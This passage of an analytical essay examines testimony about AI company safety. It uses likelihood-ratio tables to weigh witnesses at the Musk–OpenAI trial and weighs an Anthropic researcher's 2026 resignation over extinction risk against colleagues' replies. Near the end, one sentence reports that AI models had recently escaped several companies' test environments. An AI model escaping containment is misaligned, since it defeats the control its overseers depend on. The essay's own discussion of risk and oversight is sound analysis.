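The argument that rivals are worse also came up at the trial. Achiam said that Musk had wanted to race towards AGI, a plan that seemed "obviously unsafe and reckless" to Achiam at the time. This mattered in court because Musk was presenting himself as the defender of OpenAI's safety mission. Such a comparison is useful to someone deciding which company to work for or regulate first, but it has no bearing on whether OpenAI later skipped a safety review, because a company can break its own promises and still be more careful than a competitor.

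### What "I did not see it" is worth

Many defenders say only that they never saw the thing a critic describes. Let *d* be the chance that a colleague would have noticed the problem if it was real. An honest colleague will always report seeing no problem if there was none, and will report the same with probability 1 − *d* if there was one. Her report therefore multiplies the odds that the problem was real by 1 − *d*. If *d* is 5%, a listener who had put the probability of a problem at 50% would lower it to about 49%.

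If twenty such colleagues each had a separate chance of noticing, their statements multiply the odds by 0.95 twenty times, or 0.36 in total, and the listener's estimate falls to 26%. But suppose managers made the disputed decision in a meeting that none of the twenty attended, and word of it would have reached either all of them or none. Then their twenty statements provide no more evidence than one would, and the ratio stays at 0.95.

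| Each colleague's chance of noticing a real problem | After one says "I did not see it" | After twenty with separate chances | After twenty who would all have noticed or all missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 45% | 50% |
| 5% | 49% | 26% | 49% |
| 20% | 44% | 1% | 44% |
| 50% | 33% | Under 0.1% | 33% |
| 99% | 1% | Under 0.1% | 1% |

*Chance that the problem was real, for a listener who began at 50%.*

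The last row shows why one well-placed person can be enough to refute a claim. It would take about 90 colleagues with independent 5% chances to match one colleague with a 99% chance.

Real workplaces fall between the table's last two columns. Suppose there was a 10% chance that anyone would talk about the meeting afterwards, and that if someone did, each colleague had an even chance of hearing about it. Each colleague still has a 5% chance overall. But if none of the twenty heard about it, that reduces the odds only to about 0.9 of what they were, because nine times in ten there was nothing to hear. Asking 1,000 people would not reduce the odds any further.

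The figure of 0.36 also assumes that someone chose the twenty colleagues before knowing what they would say, but defenders usually volunteer. If 5% of the employees at a 770-person company noticed a real problem, about 730 would not have. The company could find twenty honest employees who had seen nothing just as easily as if there had been no problem, so their statements would have a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1. To get stronger evidence from such statements, a reporter would have to choose the employees in advance, ask all of them and count those who declined to answer.

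Honesty matters most in the people with the best access to the facts. Someone who attended the disputed meeting knows what happened, and he would deny a false claim about it. If there is a 30% chance that he would also deny a true one, his denial lowers a reader's estimate that the claim is true from 50% to only 23%. If he is the person the critic has accused, the chance that he would deny a true claim might be 90%, and the estimate would fall only to 47%. An accused chief executive's denial may therefore be little better as evidence than a denial from a colleague who was never there. The most useful witness is someone who was present and has no stake in the answer.

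Memory also limits what colleagues can report. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, the Verge's live blog (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026), describes testimony by Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who has four children with Musk. She did not remember a text message she had sent him about OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, even with the message in front of her. If a colleague had a 50% chance of noticing something and a 50% chance of remembering it years later, they would have only a 25% chance of being able to report it.

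OpenAI and Microsoft relied on negative testimony in their defence. Musk said he gave money on the understanding that OpenAI would stay true to its charitable purpose. Sam Teller, his former chief of staff, testified that he had not heard of any conditions on the donations. Teller worked closely enough with Musk to have a good chance of hearing about any. Mike Wetter, a Microsoft executive, said his company's checks before investing had found no conditions related to Musk, but under cross-examination he said Microsoft had not spoken to Musk. The checks would probably have found a written condition but could easily have missed a spoken one.

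### What dissenters were too early, too late or too far away to see

Dissenters' accounts have the same limits. Rosie Campbell worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, so she can describe changes in those years but has no inside knowledge of how the company tested its models in 2026. Musk left in February 2018, years before ChatGPT, so his complaints about OpenAI's later safety record depended on what others had seen.

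Tasha McCauley was a director from November 2018 until November 2023. She could see what Altman told the board, but she was further from the staff's daily work. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she testified that the board had been hearing about a "toxic culture" in which other people copied Altman's dishonesty. She was partly relaying what senior employees had told her about that culture. An employee who had worked under the people she described and found them honest would have been better placed to judge it.

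Yet the directors' best evidence was also negative testimony. Toner said she learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. Zilis testified that the whole board had been extremely concerned that the launch happened without any communication to them. If Altman had told the board in advance, its members would almost certainly have known, so their statements that he did not are strong evidence. An engineer's statement that Altman was always open at staff meetings does not contradict them.

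### Two witnesses on OpenAI's safety record

Campbell testified for Musk on 7 May 2026. She said OpenAI once had two long-term safety teams, superalignment and her own AGI readiness team, which worked to prepare the world for very capable AI. OpenAI dissolved both. Staff could look for other jobs at the company, but Campbell saw none that would let her continue the work she wanted to do, and about half of her team left, according to Business Insider's report *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. She also said that people often discussed AGI and safety when she joined, but that OpenAI became more focused on products over time.

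Five days later OpenAI called Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. He joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and chairs its safety and security committee, but he is not an employee, so he is not strictly a defender. His time at OpenAI overlapped with Campbell's by only a few months, so each was mostly describing a period the other had not seen from inside.

Kolter said that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI. Their work covered guardrails and evaluations, the company's framework on severe risks, training models in line with human values, rules for how models should behave, and investigations. He said that other teams had taken over some of the research of the two dissolved teams. His committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model's release. KTVU's *Live updates* quotes him as saying, "It has not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized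 profit over safety."

Lawyers called the two to support opposite sides, but most of what they said is compatible.

| Critical of OpenAI or Altman | In their defence | Can both be true? |
|---|---|---|
| Campbell: OpenAI dissolved both long-term safety teams | Kolter: other teams do some of their research | Yes |
| Campbell: about half her team left | Kolter: about 200 people work on safety | Yes |
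| Campbell: a version of GPT-4 went live in India before the safety board had reviewed it | Kolter: his committee has twice asked for a delay | Yes |
| Campbell: OpenAI became more focused on products | Kolter: in his experience, it has not put profit over safety | Yes, but they suggest opposite conclusions |
| McCauley: Altman's lies led to repeated crises | Altman: he was not trying to deceive the board | No, if a lie has to be deliberate |

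Kolter's figure of 200 is good evidence against the claim that OpenAI has stopped working on safety, but Campbell's claim was only about research on the risks of future systems far more capable than today's. A company could hire 100 more people to build guardrails for a current product, which is also safety work, while doing less of the research she cared about. Kolter's total is therefore compatible with Kokotajlo's 2024 estimate that about 16 people still worked on long-term AGI risk, even before allowing for the two years between the two figures.

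The two accounts overlap most on what happened to the dissolved teams' work. Kolter said that "some" of it continued, so Campbell could still be right that much of it had stopped. Settling this would require knowing which projects survived, how many people worked on them and how much computing power they had. An answer about OpenAI's current approach to aligning AGI would have helped most, but TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that the company declined to comment on it, though it publishes a safety framework and evaluations of its models.

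The two requests for delay are stronger evidence for OpenAI than the number of staff, because they are specific acts that put safety ahead of a release date. They would be stronger still if Kolter had said how long the delays lasted and what the committee had found. A request doesn't prove that a delay happened, although the Verge's live blog reported that the committee had delayed the releases.

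### The model in India

Campbell's most specific example was Microsoft's release of a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the safety board had evaluated it. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up the board to review models before release. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. If so, the failure was mainly Microsoft's. It still bears on OpenAI's safety record, because the review could not protect anyone if OpenAI's main partner could ignore it.

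The India test also bears on Altman's candour. Someone told McCauley about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* adds that in winter 2022 Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4, and that Toner later learned it had approved only one. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the India test had been "kind of completely ignored". Kolter could not contradict any of this from experience, because he joined OpenAI's board more than a year after it happened.

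Some accounts of the trial seem to merge the India test with a later dispute. According to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, McCauley testified that Altman wrongly claimed the legal department had excused GPT-4 Turbo from safety review before its launch in India. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, about a year after the India test, so this account probably combines two episodes. A reader who misses this could mistake a denial about one model for an answer to an accusation about the other.

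Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she said "no" when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth. Sutskever's memo had contained a similar second-hand allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, but Murati was describing what Altman had said to her.

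Murati is a good witness to what Altman told her, but the best witness to what the lawyers advised would be whoever gave the advice. Jason Kwon, whose view of the review was at issue in Sutskever's memo, could confirm or refute much of the allegation in a sentence, while hundreds of engineers who never spoke to the lawyers could add nothing. If Altman had misunderstood the advice, he could have told Murati something false without lying.

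### What Campbell conceded

When OpenAI's lawyers cross-examined Campbell, she conceded that the company probably needed a great deal of money to build AGI. She said that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company. She also conceded that the model in India had not itself presented a huge risk.

The concession about money makes OpenAI's commercial turn easier to understand, but it does not explain why the company had to dissolve the two teams. Campbell maintained that building a superintelligent model without the right safety measures would not fit the mission she had signed up for. When the lawyers raised the computing power OpenAI got through its Microsoft deals, she accepted that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her answers are consistent if the mission can be achieved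 without OpenAI building the most powerful systems itself, though OpenAI would surely dispute that.

Her concession about India matters more, because it means the incident is not evidence that OpenAI exposed the public to a dangerous model. Her complaint was about procedure. She wanted the company to set strong precedents before its models became more powerful. Even if the model turns out to be harmless, skipping a review is evidence about how reliably a company follows its rules, since nobody can know what the review would find before doing it.

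Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) reports that Campbell's comparison with xAI hurt Musk, who had already lost an attempt to keep his company's safety record out of the trial. The comparison did not contradict anything she had said about OpenAI. It probably makes her more credible, because a witness who only wanted to harm her former employer could have said that she did not know enough about xAI to judge.

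Musk's lawyers also called David Schizer, a law professor who had estimated his fees for the case so far at $300,000 to $375,000. He said a nonprofit's board could not accept a chief executive releasing a model without the required review, even if the model was safe. But he was giving an opinion on facts the lawyers had asked him to assume, so he offered a standard for judging Altman's conduct but no further evidence of what Altman had done.

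### What Achiam's testimony left out

Achiam could have said much more than Kolter about the years Campbell described. He had worked at OpenAI since 2017, first on safety research, and from September 2024 he led a team responsible for promoting the company's mission. OpenAI dissolved that team too in early 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. When he testified on 13 May, he had recently had an experience much like the one Campbell had described six days earlier.

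Achiam's evidence was mainly about Musk and OpenAI's early years. He recalled a company of about 50 people that felt like a university laboratory, and he described the argument at Musk's farewell meeting. None of this concerned the two teams that OpenAI dissolved in 2024, the model in India or Altman's honesty with the board. Campbell, a former employee, and Achiam, a current one, hardly discussed the same subject, so it would be misleading to count them as witnesses on opposite sides.

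It would be a mistake to read anything into what Achiam left out, because witnesses answer the questions that lawyers ask. OpenAI's lawyers wanted him to show that Musk had been careless about safety, and Musk's lawyers cross-examined him about his money and his tense exchanges with Brockman. Achiam said that his stake in OpenAI was worth more than $50 million, and he had already sold more than $10 million of shares. That is a reason to be cautious about anything he said in the company's favour. It matters less for the jackass remark, because dozens of colleagues could have exposed him if he had invented it.

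In July, Achiam announced that he would leave at the end of the month. He gave no specific reason and said that people could also pursue the mission outside the leading AI companies, according to 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, also left that summer, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Kolter was describing the safety teams as they were in May, so these departures do not make his description false. Achiam's departure also does not affect how accurately he remembers 2018.

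### The verdict

The nine jurors took less than two hours on 18 May to find that Musk had filed his lawsuit too late. He had accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly, and the law gave him two or three years to sue, depending on the claim. The jury's finding was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

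The jury decided that Musk had waited too long to sue, which depended on when he knew, or should have known, about the conduct he was suing over. KTVU's headline said that the verdict "sides with" Altman, which is true of the result, but a juror could have reached it whether they believed everything Campbell, Murati and McCauley said or none of it. Since the verdict was about equally likely either way, it gives an outsider almost no reason to change their view of those witnesses, or of Kolter and Achiam.

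The verdict may be a little more informative about Musk. Jurors heard him describe how he gradually came to think that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, and they may have disbelieved his dates. They may equally have thought he was sincere but too slow to act.

OpenAI's safety record was not on trial either. According to Fortune (2026), Judge Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers early on that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" and instructed them not to discuss the dangers of AI to humanity. The evidence about safety reviews came in because it bore on whether OpenAI's leaders had kept to its mission and been honest with its board. The judge dismissed the claims as too late, so she did not need to decide whether the leaders had done so.

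## Colleagues who agree on the danger and differ over staying

At the Musk trial, Campbell and Kolter gave mostly compatible accounts of OpenAI's safety teams, but their evidence suggested opposite conclusions about the company. They were often answering different questions. The fifth premise of the argument from numbers is that both sides are answering the same question. This premise fails most clearly in a case from September 2026, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI and a senior colleague who stayed said publicly that the researcher was right about the dangers.

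### Four kinds of disagreement

Suppose a company releases a model after three days of safety tests. Two employees could disagree about what happened, such as whether the tests really lasted three days. They could agree on that but judge it differently, because only one of them thinks three days was enough. They could also disagree about what will happen, such as whether the same team will be able to control next year's model, or about what to do, including whether to resign.

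Evidence that settles one of these disagreements may be useless for another. A test log would show how long the tests lasted, but not whether that was long enough. Two people with identical forecasts may also differ over whether to stay, because one has a family to support or thinks she can do more good inside the lab.

If 95% of the staff stay after a colleague resigns in protest, they have each decided to keep their job, but they have not said that the company is safe, let alone that the colleague's account of an event is false.

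### Why staying is weak evidence of safety

Many people stay in a job because they like the work or the pay, whatever they think of the company's safety record, but others stay because they are frightened. An essay in The Algorithmic Bridge describes some employees of AI companies who go to work because they believe that without them AI will kill everyone, and others who are convinced their work will save everyone. An outsider who knew only who had stayed could not tell these two groups apart.

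Suppose 95% of employees who think their company is safe stay for another year, and 85% of those who think it is dangerous also stay. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so if a listener initially put the chance that an employee thinks the company is safe at 50%, learning that she stayed should raise it only to 53%. If 97% of the worried employees stay because they fear leaving the work to less careful people, staying becomes very slight evidence of worry.

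Resigning is more informative. At the first set of rates, 15 in 100 worried employees leave, compared with 5 in 100 contented ones, a ratio of 3 to 1. A resignation is therefore evidence that the person was worried, but the worry could still be mistaken.

### Coxon's resignation and his colleagues' replies

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced in posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He had done similar work at OpenAI. Amrith Ramkumar, a reporter who interviewed him, said on PBS NewsHour that Coxon had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety.

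Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes for civilisation. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had, but were racing to be first because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He also wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded measured in the press admitted in private that they were afraid.

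Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) gives the fullest version of his public reply. He wrote that Coxon was right that people at the company earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, and he put the chance of this above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to get one.

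Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, added that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Posting in a personal capacity, he said that researchers had no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that could nudge them towards better behaviour. A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026).

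Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also agreed with much of it. He told CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," according to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei shared Coxon's worry about AI systems that improve themselves. Coxon had written that a solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, but Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

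paddo, a blogger, writes that nobody senior said Coxon was wrong. Even if that is true, the three researchers who backed him were a tiny share of Anthropic's staff of more than 5,000, and silence from the others is not assent. One colleague, Jeremy Hadfield, had sounded less alarmed about the current pace when he signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. Anthropic itself told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, which is compatible with everything Coxon had written.

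Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a blog post calling for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for binding rules. He was giving his own view of the risk and could not have been responding to Coxon's claims about Anthropic, so his post does not confirm Coxon's account either.

### What they disagreed about

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He was worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted. Coxon predicted that competition would make this policy impossible to keep.

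His statement is only weak evidence that Anthropic had cut no corners. He told Mills he had been there for four months, and paddo cites a report that he joined only in July. A new pretraining researcher could easily have missed a problem in another team's safety tests. But the admission makes him more credible, as Campbell's concession about xAI made her.

| Question | Coxon | Colleagues who stayed | Do they conflict? |
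|---|---|---|---|
| Has Anthropic compromised safety to compete? | He has not seen it do so | Hubinger: it is trying its best | No |
| Is Anthropic acting responsibly? | No | Benton: Coxon's account is broadly accurate | Unclear |
| Could AI kill everyone? | Yes, possibly by the end of the decade | Hubinger: more than a 10% chance within ten years | Not directly |
| How should companies slow down? | Perhaps with a temporary ban on improving models | Amodei: without halting training | Yes |
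| What should a worried researcher do? | He resigned | They stayed | They chose differently |

Hubinger agreed with Coxon about less than many readers may have assumed. His phrase "Jacob is correct here" introduced a sentence about what people at Anthropic believe, and he did not say that the company was acting irresponsibly. "Trying its best" doesn't rule that out, since a surgeon can do her best in an operation that nobody should have attempted. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) similarly argues in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough.

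Their forecasts also cover different periods. Coxon was writing about the end of this decade, and Hubinger about the next ten years. If the yearly risk were constant and added up to 10% over ten years, the total risk by the end of 2030 would be only about 4%. Hubinger said "more than" 10% and may think the danger will come early, so the two men could still agree. But Coxon gave no probability, so it is impossible to tell how close their estimates are.

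### The argument for leaving

Coxon makes a moral and a practical argument for leaving. The moral argument is that a few private companies have no right to risk everyone's life, however careful they are. Hopkins (2026) reports in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* that Coxon called Anthropic's approach a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack. The practical argument is that racing makes careful people less careful. Someone who accepts both arguments and works on making models more capable has a strong reason to stop.

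The hardest problem for this argument is that Anthropic can replace a pretraining researcher who resigns, perhaps with one who worries less, and continue at almost the same speed. If many worried people leave, the workforce will become less cautious, and nobody will have gained any power to stop the gamble. The practical part of the argument depends on whether leaving changes anything, but the moral part does not, since people can refuse to take part in something they think is wrong even if it will go ahead without them.

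Coxon seems to have hoped that it would. Hopkins reports that Coxon was optimistic about agreements between American companies to slow down. Coxon also asked other researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down or "call for different conditions", and they could make that call without resigning. His departure got enormous attention, but few researchers who resign can expect the same.

### The argument for staying

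Hubinger's reply did not explain why he stayed. The usual argument for staying, which Coxon attributed to his former colleagues, is that somebody will build superintelligence anyway and others would do it with less care. Marks cited commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors as reasons companies keep building. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) adds that commercial success gives Anthropic influence over policy, and that the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

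An objection to this argument is that every company can use it. If each one races because it distrusts the others, together they create the race they all fear. Coxon told Mills that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing ahead.

Whether a careful company reduces the risk by joining the race depends on how much its entry makes everyone hurry, as an invented example shows. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless company builds superintelligence first and 10% if a careful one does. If the careful company joins and has an even chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 20% to 15%. But if its entry also makes everyone hurry, and that raises both risks by half, the overall risk is 22.5%, higher than if it had stayed out. The two effects cancel out if hurrying raises both risks by a third.

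The argument also requires the careful company to have enough time to act carefully. CA23 thinks Anthropic's strategy is to build the most capable AI it can control, then pause and spend its lead over competitors on alignment research. On current evidence, CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. Hubinger himself says the company does not yet have a plan for the problem it would need to solve in that time.

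This objection is stronger against the company's strategy than against one person's decision to stay. An employee could think that Anthropic should never have joined the race but that its alignment team should have good people now that it has. The effect of leaving also depends on the job. A pretraining researcher's departure takes away a little of the company's ability to make models more powerful, whereas an alignment researcher's takes away some of its ability to control them. Coxon and Hubinger could therefore both have been right while following the same rule, to do whatever most reduces the danger. The two kinds of work aren't fully separate, though, because better-behaved models are easier to sell, and the revenue helps pay for the next model.

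*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes leaving and staying as two responses to the same trap, in which nobody believes they can stop alone. That seems right about the structure of the dispute, but it assumes Hubinger stayed because he accepted this reasoning. He may have had other reasons he did not give.

### What the audience learned from Hubinger

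Hubinger's reply was strong evidence for Coxon's claim about what people at Anthropic believed. Coxon, as a recent recruit, might not have known what the senior safety staff thought, but Hubinger was one of those staff and was reporting his own views. His statement that there was no plan was also valuable, because he would almost certainly have known about a plan if there were one.

Axios reports that critics of AI companies see such warnings as a way for Anthropic and OpenAI to exaggerate the power of their products, raise their valuations and attract regulation that favours them. Coxon had less to gain from this than most, because he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owned OpenAI shares, which gave him a financial reason not to attack that company. Hubinger still worked for a company that was about to sell shares to the public, so a financial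 motive is harder to rule out in his case, although admitting that the company had no plan would be an odd way to promote it.

Much of this was already public, so the exchange was news mainly to people who did not follow the subject. Ten months earlier, Hubinger had adapted an internal Anthropic document into a post, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025). He thought most current models were pretty well aligned but remained "very worried" about future ones. According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, Coxon acknowledged that he was not revealing secrets about what industry leaders believed.

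The reply adds much less to the case that AI is so dangerous. Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate, and the colleagues who backed Coxon had not formed their views independently. In his 2025 post, Hubinger thanked Marks and Benton for discussions and comments. A 2022 survey of machine learning researchers is a broader source. Nolan reports that the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, or 10% when the question was about losing control of AI. Nolan describes the second figure as close to Hubinger's, but Hubinger's estimate covers only ten years and the survey set no such limit, so Hubinger is considerably more pessimistic.

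### How far the two statements travelled

Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, according to paddo. Lichtenberg gives 6.1 million for the post Jan Leike made when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024, and about 1 million for the one Mrinank Sharma made when he left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026. These figures count views, and one person can view a post several times, but the Associated Press, in a report carried by MPR News, treated them as numbers of people.

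paddo argues that Coxon's post spread because serving colleagues confirmed it. The timing allows for this. X encodes the time of posting in each post's identification number, and the two posts linked by Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, are about 83 minutes apart, so most of the views probably came after Hubinger's reply. One ally inside the company may also have made Coxon harder to dismiss, much as one ally helped people resist the majority in Asch's experiments.

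There are other good explanations, however. Coxon credited timing, since AI models had recently escaped from several companies' test environments. The Wall Street Journal had also published an interview with him shortly before he posted. Lichtenberg points to growing public anger about data centres, and to what Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep encountering it. A cascade can spread true or false claims. The size of Coxon's audience therefore does not make his warning more credible than Sharma's.

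Lichtenberg and paddo compare resignations by their view counts but give no count for Hubinger's reply. Many readers would have seen it only in news reports, which often shortened it. Nolan, Lichtenberg, Gizmodo and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that Hubinger agreed with Coxon but left out his belief that Anthropic was trying its best. That was the only part of his reply that defended the company, and the closest he came to explaining why he still worked there.
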